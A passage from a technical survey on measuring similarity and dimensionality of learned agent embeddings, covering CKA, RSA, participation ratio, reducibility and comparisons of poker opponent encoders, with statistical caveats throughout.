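Researchers have tested these measures on networks whose similarity they could judge in some other way. The most extensive test is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 measures on image, language and graph models. In one part, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in the random seed and checked whether pairs with more similar representations also gave more similar outputs.

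Similarity between networks' representations was at best moderately correlated with similarity in their outputs or accuracy. In the examples reported in detail, the rank correlation between linear CKA and similarity of outputs was 0.58 for a graph network, 0.48 for a language model and 0.30 for an image classifier. For similarity of accuracy, the correlations were 0.27, −0.06 and 0.36, respectively. With ten networks there are only 45 pairs, and each network appears in nine of them, so these figures are not very precise.

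Other tests used networks that ought to form groups, such as networks trained on labels with different amounts of random error. No measure did well everywhere. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. Small choices also affected the results. For the same graph network, Procrustes alignment correlated with output similarity at 0.63 when Klabunde and colleagues rescaled all representations to the same overall size, and at −0.18 when they did not.

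Wu and colleagues compared 35 image models to find which measures best separate model families. They scored each measure by subtracting the average similarity between families from the average similarity within them, then dividing by the spread of the similarity scores. Procrustes alignment scored 3.03, and linear regression, which ignores more differences, scored 2.02. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the distances between pairs of inputs in one network with those in the other, scored 3.95. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also found that RSA and linear CKA were among the most reliable at recovering known groups, but concludes that no single measure is complete. Separating families is a questionable standard for stability, though, because networks from different families may have learned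 similar representations, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

Khaous and Wisniewski had a more direct standard, because the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract place each vowel in a plane and so give the distances between vowels without using any network. They compared these distances with those in 27 representations of speech, across 15 languages. RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes alignment ranked the representations almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Excluding the untrained and other control networks lowered the correlations to between 0.78 and 0.91.

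The choice of vowels mattered more. In English, drawing a different set of five vowels changed the measured advantage of pretrained models over simple sound features by 0.146 on average, although the advantage was only 0.0545. The choice of agents can matter just as much. Among agents with the same goal, A and C differ only in the scale of the cost, so their CKA is 1, compared with 0.71 for all four agents. An experimenter should therefore say which agents went into a comparison, and compare all modellers on the same agents.

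Scores also rise when there are few agents and many coordinates, a bias that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) aims to correct. If two modellers fill their embeddings with independent random numbers, linear CKA is about d/(n + d) on average, for n agents and d coordinates. With 120 agents, that is 0.06 for eight coordinates and 0.52 for 128. A CKA of 0.6 could be strong evidence of agreement with eight coordinates but almost none with 128. Corrected versions of CKA exist, but shuffling the agents in one table gives a baseline for any measure, as it does for clustering scores.

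### The information in repeated runs

The measures so far compare the positions of points, so they are less suitable for an embedding that represents each agent by a distribution, as ToMnet with a bottleneck does. Two distributions with different centres may overlap so much that the prediction net can hardly distinguish them. *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces* (Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett, 2024) adapts two measures for such embeddings, normalised mutual information (NMI) and variation of information (VI), which the section on clustering applied to groups.

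The original formulas compare the information shared by two groupings U and V with the entropy of each. For a noisy embedding, the entropy includes the noise, so even two identical embeddings would not get a perfect score. Murphy and colleagues replace each entropy with the information shared by two independent draws, U and U′, from the same embedding:

NMI(U, V) = I(U; V) / √(I(U; U′) I(V; V′)),

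VI(U, V) = I(U; U′) + I(V; V′) − 2I(U; V).

Identical embeddings now have an NMI of 1 and a VI of 0, whatever the noise. Suppose every coordinate in modellers A and C has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A still identifies all four agents, but the noise hides much of C's information about the cost. Their NMI is about 0.94 and their VI about 0.28 bits, compared with 1 and 0 without noise.

A fast estimate of these quantities uses the overlap between the distributions of each pair of inputs. It can't measure more information than the logarithm of the number of inputs in the sample, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 images and 6.9 bits for 120 agents. For embeddings that hold more, Murphy and colleagues used a slower estimate based on random draws.

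Locatello and colleagues showed that the random seed strongly affects how well image models separate factors. Murphy and colleagues used many of the same models to test whether the information itself also changes. They first compared single coordinates across 50 runs of a model with ten coordinates and a bottleneck like ToMnet's. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes, coordinates were mostly inconsistent between runs when the penalty on information was weak, except for a group that stored size. With a penalty four times as strong, coordinates for horizontal position, vertical position and size recurred across runs.

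Coordinates that were consistent across runs were not always disentangled. On pictures of cars, the runs repeatedly divided the information into the same seven parts, but three of these mixed the camera's position with properties of the car. This mixing would have lowered a disentanglement score, and the score would not have shown that training repeatedly produced the same coordinates. In an agent model, a similar result would suggest that the objective favours a particular mixture of goal and cost, so training with more seeds would be unlikely to separate them.

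Murphy and colleagues compared whole embeddings in groups of five runs and found that the information was largely the same from run to run, even where its division among coordinates varied. This agreement means little for the car images, because most of the models distinguished nearly all of the almost 18,000 images, and any two embeddings that identify every input share all their information. Two modellers that identify every agent would also share all their information, even if their embeddings differed completely in which agents they represented as similar.

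The results for photographs of toys are more informative, because no model held more than about 80 per cent of the information that identifies an image. Agreement on these photographs depended on the training method. For two methods, it stayed fairly high even as a stronger penalty removed much of the information. For another, it varied strongly with the penalty, although the amount of information did not. Agreement also dropped during training, at about the point where the models began to encode much more information. It then recovered, and by the end the runs held nearly the same information. Two modellers compared early in training might therefore look less stable than they would at the end.

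### Similar representations with different decisions

Much of this section has concerned models that make similar predictions from different representations. *Agent Embeddings* (Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2019) reported the reverse in pole-balancing networks, which are themselves agents rather than models of other agents. Each network has a single hidden layer of 30 units and moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The study compared ten good networks, which lasted about 191 steps, with ten bad ones, which lasted about 29. Random moves keep the pole up for 22 steps.

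They ran all the networks on the same 10,000 states and correlated the absolute activations of every unit in one network with those of every unit in another. They then paired the units in two ways, once giving each unit its own partner and once letting several units share the same best partner. The *convergence distance* is the total correlation lost by forbidding shared partners. It is zero if the two networks differ only in the order of their units.

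| Networks | Distance in the hidden layer (± standard deviation) | Distance in the output layer (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.75 ± 1.96 | 0.32 ± 0.49 |
| Bad | 3.13 ± 1.70 | 0.09 ± 0.11 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that good networks have similar representations but make different decisions, while bad networks have less similar representations but make similar decisions. Their explanation is that the order of moves may matter less than the balance between left and right. For example, the sequences "left, right, left, right" and "right, left, right, left" differ at every step but may both keep the pole up, whereas going left every time soon drops it.

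The evidence about decisions is stronger than the evidence about representations. Ten networks form 45 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the difference of 0.38 in the hidden layer would be about one standard error, and the difference of 0.23 in the output layer about three. The pairs share networks, so the true uncertainty is larger. Chang and colleagues also drew the networks from a generator trained on the weights of other networks, which may have made them more or less alike than networks trained separately.

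The convergence distance can be low even when no unit has a good match. For the plain correlations between modellers A and B, it is zero because every coordinate of A correlates equally strongly with both of B's, so forbidding shared partners does not weaken the matches. The average correlation between the matched units would have been more informative.

Models with similar representations can still make different predictions. Suppose two modellers both embed agents as A does, but the first computes the probability of a left turn as σ(2x + y) and the second as σ(x + 2y). Their CKA and matched correlation are both 1, but for the agent (+1, −1), the first gives a left turn a probability of 73 per cent and the second 27 per cent.

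## Reducibility: how small the embedding can be made

Two modellers can make the same predictions from embeddings of different lengths, so at least the longer embedding may have more dimensions than it needs. An embedding is *reducible* if an experimenter can cut it to fewer dimensions without losing information about the agents. The difference L(k) − L(d) measures what is lost in going from d dimensions to k, where L is either the prediction loss on test agents or a probe's error on some factor. An experimenter can make the cut in three ways, which test different things.

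- *Dropping coordinates.* The experimenter replaces a coordinate with its population average and leaves the others alone. This tests whether the modeller can do without that coordinate, so the result depends on the choice of axes.
- *Projecting on principal components.* The first principal component is the direction in which the embeddings vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The experimenter keeps the first k. This tests whether the embeddings lie close to a flat k-dimensional subspace, whichever way it points.
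- *Retraining.* The experimenter trains a new modeller whose embedding has only k numbers. This tests whether k numbers are enough for a modeller of that design, not whether the original embedding has unused dimensions.

Modeller A from the four-agent example stores each agent as (g, c) and computes the probability of a left turn as σ(2x + y). The table gives its average loss at that junction, first with the original prediction net and then with a new net fitted to what remains of the embedding.

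| What the embedding keeps | Original prediction net | New prediction net |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and cost | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Goal only | 0.443 | 0.437 |
| Cost only | 0.703 | 0.668 |
| Nothing | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| One retrained number, 2g + c | – | 0.387 |

Dropping either coordinate increases the loss, but a retrained modeller could store both coordinates as the single number 2g + c without increasing it. With the original prediction net, keeping only the cost coordinate is worse than keeping neither, because the net gives low-movement-cost and high-movement-cost agents the probabilities that would suit an average goal, and these are too extreme when the goal varies. Experimenters should therefore report whether they used the original prediction net or a new one.

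### Explained variance and the participation ratio

Principal components come from the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the variances along the components. The share of the variance that the first k components keep is

EV(k) = (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

The *participation ratio* summarises all the eigenvalues in one number:

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ².

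If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count of dimensions. Adding a tiny nonzero eigenvalue raises the matrix's rank by one but hardly changes the ratio, which never exceeds the rank. If the number of principal components kept equals the ratio, they typically explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variance.

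The average embeddings of agents A and B both have eigenvalues of 1 and 1, so their ratio is 2²/2 = 2. C stores the cost as ±0.1, so its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01 and its ratio is 1.01²/1.0001, or about 1.02. By this measure, C is almost one-dimensional. But keeping only its first component preserves 99 per cent of the variance and loses all information about the cost, so the accuracy of a probe for the cost falls from 100 per cent to 50. Conversely, projecting A on the direction (2, 1) discards half of its variance without changing any prediction at the junction.

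Trained networks can have the same problem as C. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to give two yes/no answers about the same input, one a simple linear function of the input and the other a complicated nonlinear one. The network got both right on new inputs, and its last layer read both from the same representation in the same way. But the linear answer accounted for over half of the variance in that representation, and the nonlinear one for only about 5 per cent. When plotted on the first several principal components, the representations clustered clearly by the linear answer and showed little trace of the nonlinear one.

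The gap arose partly because the network learned the easy answer first, and training it on the hard one beforehand narrowed the gap. Features common in the data also tend to take up more variance. A modeller might therefore represent a rare or hard-to-infer property, such as a high movement cost in a fifth of the agents, in a small component even if its predictions depend on that property.

Large components can also be useless. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) reports that in several pretrained image encoders, the first principal component correlates with backgrounds and distractors that don't matter for the task. *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (2026) argues more generally that the directions with the most variance may contain no information about the quantity a decision depends on. The experimenter therefore can't tell from variance whether a reduction is safe, and has to check the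 predictions or the probes.

### Errors in the participation ratio

Estimates of the ratio are also biased. Chun and colleagues show that it comes out too low when there are few samples. For n agents and an embedding whose coordinates the experimenter observes in full, their approximation implies

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/n + 1/PR(true).

With 120 agents, a true ratio of 60 would come out as about 40, and a true ratio of 8 as 7.5. The approximation assumes large numbers and embeddings of similar length, so the 7.5 is only rough, but the comparison suggests that the bias matters mainly for large embeddings.

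Noise pushes the ratio up. Suppose an embedding of 32 numbers stores one factor with a variance of 1, and every coordinate also has noise with a variance of 0.1. The ratio is 11.6, although the embedding holds only one property of the agents. Averaging ten episodes per agent cuts the noise variance to 0.01 and the ratio to 1.7. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of transformers, found that the variance of this kind of noise differed by a factor of 700 between training seeds. Differences in raw ratio between such runs could largely reflect differences in noise. Both papers correct for noise by splitting the data. A modeller can do this by embedding each agent twice from separate episodes and using the covariance between the two sets of embeddings, where independent noise cancels on average.

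Another version of the ratio leaves out variance that the next stage of the network does not use. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, applies the formula to the part of one brain area's activity that predicts activity in another. For a modeller, the experimenter can apply the formula to the weighted sums that the prediction net computes from the embedding. Suppose there are two junctions, where the sums are 2g + c and g + 2c. Their covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 9 and 1, so the ratio is 1.22. A, B and C all get this value because they compute the same sums, whereas the ordinary ratio is different for C than for A and B. In a deep prediction net, this version leaves out only what the first layer does not use, and later layers may not use everything that remains.

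### The curve of performance against dimensions

The most informative way to report a reduction is a curve of test performance against the number of dimensions kept, starting from zero. The zero point is the baseline, where the modeller knows only the population. For C, the loss falls from 0.693 with no components to 0.443 with one and 0.387 with two. The first component provides 81 per cent of this improvement, although it holds 99 per cent of the variance. Each factor can also have its own curve. C's curve for the goal reaches 100 per cent at the first component, while its curve for the cost stays at 50 per cent until the second.

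The experimenter should choose the directions using training agents and measure performance on other agents. The number of dimensions at which performance levels off is the number needed for that purpose. A late improvement means that a component with little variance holds useful information.

*ABLE* (2026) plots such a curve for vectors that represent whole language models. It reduces them by random projection, which approximately preserves distances, and tests how well the reduced vectors predict relations between the models at sizes from 4 to 1,024. Performance was poor at 4 and levelled off at about 256. Language models are much more complicated than gridworld agents, so the figure of 256 doesn't carry over to ToMnet.

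If dropping every combination of coordinates takes too long, the experimenter can estimate their importance first. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues did this for the four encoders in MIX by multiplying each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it. The product estimates, to first order, how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. In Kuhn poker, importance shifted towards the encoders trained to predict the opponent's observations and future states. Such an estimate can miss redundancy. If two encoders hold the same information, both may look important even though the policy needs only one of them.

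### The smallest embedding that a task allows

A reduction has a cost if it merges two agents for which the modeller should make different predictions. For the random agents of Rabinowitz and colleagues, whose five moves have fixed probabilities π₁ to π₅, we can work out exactly what an embedding has to keep. If an agent has made move a nₐ times, the probability of its record is

π₁^n₁ · π₂^n₂ · π₃^n₃ · π₄^n₄ · π₅^n₅,

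whatever the order of the moves and wherever the agent stood. After N moves in total, and with the Dirichlet parameter α from before, the best estimate of the probability that the next move is a is

(α + nₐ) / (5α + N).

The five counts are therefore a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps everything in the record that is relevant to the prediction. The prediction also depends on the prior, but the prior is the same for the whole population, so the network can store it in its weights.

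Suppose α = 3 and an agent has moved left six times, up twice, right once and down once, and has never stayed still. The best prediction for its next action is 36 per cent for left, 20 per cent for up, 16 per cent each for right and down, and 12 per cent for staying still. With α = 0.01, the same counts give 60, 20, 10, 10 and 0.1 per cent.

ToMnet embedded each of these agents in two numbers, and the embeddings lay along distinct directions depending on the agent's move counts. Two numbers can be enough partly because the records were short. With at most ten past moves, there are 3,003 possible sets of counts, so even one number could take a different value for each set, although the network would have to distinguish very small differences in that number.

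Another reason is that some sets of counts hardly ever occur. Suppose a modeller represents the five moves as evenly spaced arrows of length 1 in the plane, and adds up the arrows for the moves it observes. The five arrows sum to zero, so an agent with counts (6, 1, 1, 1, 1) gets the same embedding as one with (5, 0, 0, 0, 0). With α = 3, the best predictions for the first move are 36 and 40 per cent, so sharing an embedding does little harm. With α = 0.01, they are 60 and 99 per cent, but agents in that population almost never use all five moves, so sharing an embedding hardly affects the average loss. The embedding size a modeller needs therefore depends on the population as well as on the predictions.

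The shortcut of giving each set of counts its own value stops working when records are very long. An agent's move frequencies then approach its true probabilities, which have four degrees of freedom because they sum to 1. A continuous embedding therefore needs at least four numbers to give every such agent a different value.

Reinforcement learning has a general version of this idea. Two states are *bisimilar* if every action gives the same expected reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to each group of equivalent states. Merging all bisimilar states gives the coarsest description that still predicts the next reward and the next state. Albers, Suau de Castro and Oliehoek (2021), in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, use a distance that is zero only for bisimilar states:

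d(s, s′) = maxₐ [c_R |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c_T K(P(s, a), P(s′, a))].

R is the expected reward, P is the distribution of next states, and c_R and c_T are constants. K is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, where d is the distance between two states. d appears on both sides of the equation, so an algorithm has to find the smallest d that satisfies it.

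To apply the idea to a modeller, we can replace states with records of behaviour. Two records are equivalent if they lead to the same predictions now and after any further observations. For example, an agent with no recorded moves and an agent that has made each move once both get a prediction of 20 per cent for every move. If each then moves left, the best prediction that it will move left again, with α = 0.01, is 96 per cent for the first agent and 33 per cent for the second. Without the second condition, an embedding could merge these two records, and its predictions would then be right for the next move but badly wrong for the one after it.

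### Irreducible features in language models

Research on language models uses "reducible" in another sense. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, ask whether a feature with several dimensions is really a combination of simpler features. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions:

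- *Separable.* The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- *Mixture.* The inputs fall into two sets that don't overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them. An example is a code for dog breeds with one coordinate per breed, because a dog of one breed has zeros for all the others.

A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. Real features rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the feature's parts over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around zero in some direction.

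An embedding can be reducible in one sense but not the other. A's goal and cost are independent, so Engels and colleagues would call the pair reducible, but dropping either coordinate loses a factor. ToMnet's tetrahedron of four preferred objects is also reducible in their sense, as a mixture, because no agent has two preferred objects. But placing four points at equal distances takes three dimensions.

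Engels and colleagues' main example of an irreducible feature is the days of the week, which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange in order around a circle. The two coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other however the circle is rotated. To search GPT-2 for such features, they grouped similar directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The group for days of the week ranked ninth out of 1,000 on a combination of the two indices.

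They also tested whether models use the circle. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B answered 29. At least in the early layers, moving the starting day's representation to another day's place on the circle changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer.

Researchers disagree about whether the positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day towards its neighbours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the circle is really seven separate states. They found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the time of day moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Moving a day along the circle barely changed the hour that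 the model predicted for an event, whereas moving it in another direction changed the prediction by one to two hours. The definition of irreducibility doesn't require a continuous circle, but Engels and colleagues note that continuity would lower the mixture index. The new results therefore make weekdays a less clear case of irreducibility.

An agent's preferred compass direction could be a similar feature. Suppose each agent tends to drift in one of eight directions, and agents with neighbouring directions behave alike. A natural embedding places them on a circle, with one east–west coordinate and one north–south coordinate. Its participation ratio is 2, and dropping the north–south coordinate merges north-east with south-east. The experimenter could test whether the modeller uses the circle by rotating an agent's embedding and checking whether the predicted moves turn with it. The experimenter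 could also try directions halfway between the eight to test whether the modeller has learned a continuous range or just eight cases.

The indices also depend on the population. In a crossed population, A's embedding has a separability index of 0. If goal and cost match in 90 of 100 agents, the index rises to about 0.47 bits, even though the modeller stores the two properties in the same way. A crossed dataset is therefore as useful here as it is for probing.

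### Whether a small embedding is better

A two-number embedding can be plotted directly and gives a probe less room to memorise agents. For the planning agents, Rabinowitz and colleagues found no substantial difference between embeddings of two and eight numbers, and a plot of a two-number embedding clearly showed each agent's preferred object. But for the trained agents, ToMnet trained poorly with two numbers. With a bottleneck, it left four of the embedding's numbers unused, but a ToMnet built with only four might not have trained as well. Spare dimensions may help during training even if the finished embedding doesn't need them. A two-number version might also work with different settings, since Rabinowitz and colleagues chose settings that seemed sensible and did not search for the best ones.

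The most direct recent test in opponent modelling is Santosh's master's thesis, *Integrating Agent Modelling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024). Santosh trained an autoencoder to compress how often the other agents took each action and gave the compressed vector to a learning agent's policy. In Simple Spread, a basic cooperative task, about ten dimensions gave the highest return, but the advantage was not statistically significant. In MMM2, a battle between teams with several types of unit, 32 dimensions did best. In both tasks, 64 did clearly worse. Santosh suggests using somewhat fewer dimensions than the number of quantities the autoencoder has to reconstruct.

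These returns measure how useful the vector was to a policy, not what information it contained. A vector of 64 numbers may contain everything that one of 32 does and still be harder for the policy to learn from. The other agents were also learning, so the behaviour the vector had to describe kept changing. Modelling them at all brought a marginal benefit in MMM2, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions about the best size.

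In related fields, larger embeddings have sometimes done better. *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (2025) trained 475 agents to sort short sequences, with embeddings of 2 to 128 dimensions. Results improved up to about 30 dimensions and then generally levelled off. The paper distinguishes the capacity an agent needs to perform well from extra capacity that may encourage a more structured representation. Measuring task performance alone could therefore miss the benefit of a larger embedding, because performance could level off first.

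The main argument against the smallest possible embedding is that it may work poorly on new tasks. The single number 2g + c is enough to predict the left turn. But when the four agents are ordered from the highest value of 2g + c to the lowest, their values of c are +1, −1, +1 and −1, so a classifier with one threshold can get the cost right for at most three of them. A learner that needs the cost would do much better with A's two coordinates, even though the second dimension doesn't improve the original prediction.

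Albers and colleagues found some evidence of this trade-off in networks that learned to navigate a 3-by-3 grid. Networks with small hidden layers tended to group states by the values of the available actions, which lost distinctions that the original task didn't need. They then changed how movement worked, froze the hidden layer and retrained only the output. Among hidden layers of 3 to 60 units, the largest generally had the lowest errors with two of the three input formats, and medium-sized ones did best with the third. Larger layers also give the new output more features, so the lower errors may not come entirely from what the hidden layer had learned.

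The same study also added a training term that pulled hidden-layer distances towards bisimulation distances, and this reduced the errors after the change for all but the very small networks. The networks acted in a tiny environment and did not model other agents, but a similar term could help a modeller keep distinctions that matter for later predictions. A penalty on information, like ToMnet's bottleneck, could remove those distinctions.

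## What comparisons on shared data have found

Choosing between two modellers requires testing both on the same agents and deciding which scores matter. In the master's thesis *Evaluating Multi-Agent Modeller Representations*, Demke (2022) adapted measures from representation learning for this kind of comparison. Demke generated two datasets and used them to analyse modellers with embeddings of various sizes. Some were built on LSTMs and others on transformers, which are networks that process a whole sequence at once by weighing its parts against each other. Demke concludes that such measures give a more complete and nuanced picture of a modeller's representations than performance alone.

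A more complete evaluation isn't enough on its own to choose a modeller. More recent comparisons have tested embeddings on particular uses, such as recognising an opponent or predicting how much it will win, and the best encoder for one use was not always best for another.

### Making the comparison fair

Two modellers can get different scores for reasons unrelated to how they represent agents. An experimenter can exclude most of these reasons by following seven rules.

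1. Give every modeller the same episodes and the same split. Some agents are harder to predict than others. In the poker experiments of Wang and colleagues, always guessing the average payoff gave a squared error of 0.305 on one set of Leduc agents and 0.374 on another.
2. Match the embedding sizes and the amount of training. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, agents that sorted sequences of eight items had an average accuracy of 74.3 per cent after 2 million training iterations and 90.7 per cent after 10 million. A modeller that trains five times as long as its rival may therefore look like a better design.
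3. Change one thing at a time. If one modeller is a transformer with a contrastive objective and the other is an LSTM that predicts actions, the experimenter should also train the two missing combinations.
4. Train each modeller with several random seeds. If the modellers share the same data for each seed, compare them seed by seed, so that an unusually hard set of agents affects both.
5. Include a mean predictor and an untrained encoder as baselines.
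6. Report an interval for every score. With three seeds, a 95 per cent interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side. With ten seeds, it extends about 0.7. These intervals cover only the variation between seeds, so the experimenter should also resample the test agents.
7. Choose the measures before looking at the results. If two modellers are equally good and each of ten independent measures has a 5 per cent chance of showing a false difference, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will.

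### The poker comparison

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of turning a poker agent into a vector. Their main results come from agents with randomly initialised networks. They trained the encoders on 500 of these agents and tested them on another 500, so the results measure strong generalisation.

- *Raw weights.* The vector contains all the parameters of the agent's network.
- *Weight autoencoder.* A network compresses the parameters and learns to reconstruct them.
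- *Functional autoencoder.* This also compresses the parameters, but the reconstructed network only has to choose actions with the same probabilities as the original.
- *Action table.* The vector lists the probability of every action in every situation. It has 24 numbers in Kuhn poker and 2,808 in Leduc, and requires no training.
- *Trajectory encoder.* A transformer receives records of play and learns to give similar embeddings to two records of the same agent, and different embeddings to records of different agents.
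- *Grover encoder.* This is the encoder of Grover and colleagues with their hybrid training, which combines imitation and identification.

Only the trajectory and Grover encoders model agents in the usual sense, because they work from observed behaviour. The other methods need access to the agent's network.

The payoff tests used a linear predictor on the frozen embeddings. One test predicted an agent's average payoff against an opponent that acts at random. The other used two agents' embeddings to predict the payoff when they played each other. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced squared error compared with always predicting the mean, averaged over three seeds.

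| Representation | Kuhn, random opponent | Kuhn, two agents | Leduc, random opponent | Leduc, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | −16.9 | −6.9 | −10.3 | −3.6 |
| Weight autoencoder | 0.0 | −10.0 | 0.0 | −5.1 |
| Functional autoencoder | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Action table | 71.9 | 78.0 | 22.0 | out of memory |
| Trajectory encoder | 71.1 | 47.2 | 27.8 | 8.6 |
| Grover encoder | 72.4 | 51.6 | 32.3 | 18.7 |

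### Why the weights were no help

Predictions from an agent's weights were no better than guessing the average, even though the weights determine everything the agent does. One reason is that very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the vector of weights but none of the agent's moves. Each network also has over 130,000 weights, far too many for a linear predictor trained on at most 500 agents. When Wang and colleagues used raw weights to predict how much the best possible opponent would win from a Leduc agent, the error was about nine times that of guessing the average.

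The functional autoencoder should be less affected by the reordering problem, because its training rewards only matching behaviour. In Kuhn poker, its errors against the random opponent equalled those of the mean predictor to four decimal places on every seed. This would happen if the encoder gave every agent nearly the same embedding. In Leduc poker, it trained on only 2 per cent of the dataset for 50 passes, whereas the trajectory encoder trained on all of its data for 200 passes. The zeros therefore show that these autoencoders failed, but they are weak evidence against the method.

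### The action table in small and large games

In Kuhn poker, the action table was by far the best input for predicting payoffs between two agents. It describes the agent completely, and its 24 numbers are few enough for a linear predictor to handle. Its score was still well short of perfect because payoffs depend on products of the table's entries, such as the probability of checking times the probability of calling a later bet, and a linear predictor can't multiply its inputs.

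In Leduc poker, the table did worse than both learned encoders at predicting payoffs against the random opponent. The table gives a linear predictor 2,808 inputs but at most 500 agents to learn from, so the predictor can fit the training payoffs in infinitely many ways, most of which predict poorly for other agents. The learned encoders compress each agent into 128 numbers, which makes this kind of overfitting less likely.

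The reversal is less certain than it appears from the averages. The mean predictor's error depends only on the agents, but in Leduc it was 0.383, 0.247 and 0.419 in the table's three runs and 0.305, 0.374 and 0.329 in the encoders' runs. The table and the encoders were evidently run on different agents, contrary to the first rule above. The reduction in error also varied widely between runs, at 27, 9 and 30 per cent for the table and 19, 23 and 41 per cent for the trajectory encoder.

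The comparison is cleaner in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game in which each player secretly rolls a four-sided die and the players take turns making claims about both dice. The mean predictor's errors match here, so the agents were probably the same. Against the random opponent, the Grover encoder reduced the error by 67.2 per cent, the action table by 63.7 and the trajectory encoder by 56.6, and the order was the same on all three seeds. Only the Grover encoder beat the table in this game, although Wang and colleagues write that learned encoders overtake it as games become more complex.

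### Recognising agents and predicting payoffs

The ranking of the two learned encoders depends on the task. For the identification test, Wang and colleagues recorded ten episodes of each of 500 agents, trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of five episodes per agent, and tested it on the other five. Guessing would be right 0.2 per cent of the time. The table gives each classifier's accuracy as a percentage.

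| Encoder | Kuhn | Leduc | Liar's Dice | Noughts and crosses with hidden moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 47.9 | 57.8 | 89.5 | 97.5 |
| Grover | 25.7 | 38.9 | 76.6 | 95.8 |

In the two poker games, the trajectory encoder's lead is many times the variation between seeds. The trajectory encoder was also ahead when the classifier had only one training episode per agent. In this setting, a nearest-neighbour classifier in Leduc was right 35.1 per cent of the time with the trajectory encoder and 17.2 per cent with the Grover encoder.

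The Kuhn scores can't come from single hands. A hand can unfold in only 30 ways (six deals times five betting sequences), or 60 if the agent may sit in either seat. A classifier given one hand can therefore name at most 60 of the 500 agents, and would be right at most 12 per cent of the time. Each record must contain many hands, or some information beyond the cards, moves and payoffs, so the 47.9 per cent score doesn't measure how much one hand reveals about a player.

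The Grover encoder predicted payoffs better, with the lower error in 23 of 24 comparisons across four games, two payoff tests and three seeds. The largest gap was in noughts and crosses with hidden moves, where the Grover encoder reduced the error against the random opponent by 48.5 per cent and the trajectory encoder reduced it by 9.0 per cent. The Grover encoder's lead against the random opponent in Leduc, 32.3 to 27.8, is not convincing by itself, because the trajectory encoder was ahead on one of the three seeds.

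Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. Imitation trains an embedding to capture how often an agent takes each action, and these frequencies determine the payoff. Contrastive training only trains embeddings to distinguish agents, and it ignores an embedding's length, which might contain information about payoffs. This explanation is plausible, but the encoders also have different architectures. The Grover encoder averages one vector per move, which naturally preserves frequencies whatever the objective. Training the transformer with the hybrid objective and the averaging network with the contrastive one would separate the effects of objective and architecture.

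### Why no single ranking follows

Recognizing an agent and predicting its payoffs require different information. Suppose payoffs depend only on how often an agent bluffs. An embedding that stores only this frequency is enough to predict payoffs perfectly, but it can't distinguish two agents that bluff equally often. If an embedding instead gives each agent its own arbitrary code, it identifies every agent, but a predictor can't use the code to predict the payoffs of an agent it hasn't trained on.

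Averaging the scores would only hide the choice of how much each one should count. In Leduc, the plain average of the identification score and the two payoff scores is 31.4 for the trajectory encoder and 30.0 for the Grover encoder. If each payoff score counts double, the averages are 26.1 and 28.2, so the order reverses. The data don't determine the right weights, and the scores are in different units.

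The results also depend on the population of agents. Among Kuhn agents generated by PSRO, which trains each new agent against a mixture of earlier ones, the trajectory encoder reduced the error against the random opponent by 20.4 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent for agents with random networks. The error itself was slightly smaller for the PSRO agents, at 0.019 compared with 0.024. The percentage reduction was smaller because the PSRO agents' payoffs varied less, which left less variation for any encoder to explain.

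The two encoders did about equally well on some tasks. A classifier that sorted Leduc agents into five classes by how often they bet or raise was right 56.0 per cent of the time with the trajectory encoder and 56.3 per cent with the Grover encoder. Wang and colleagues did not test either encoder on predicting how much the best possible opponent would win. Their tables also do not include an untrained encoder, so it is unclear how much of each score came from training.

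### Knowing an opponent but not how to beat it

Wang and colleagues describe the payoff test with two agents as a test of whether embeddings capture how strategies interact. The linear predictor they used can't measure this. From the embeddings z₁ and z₂, it computes
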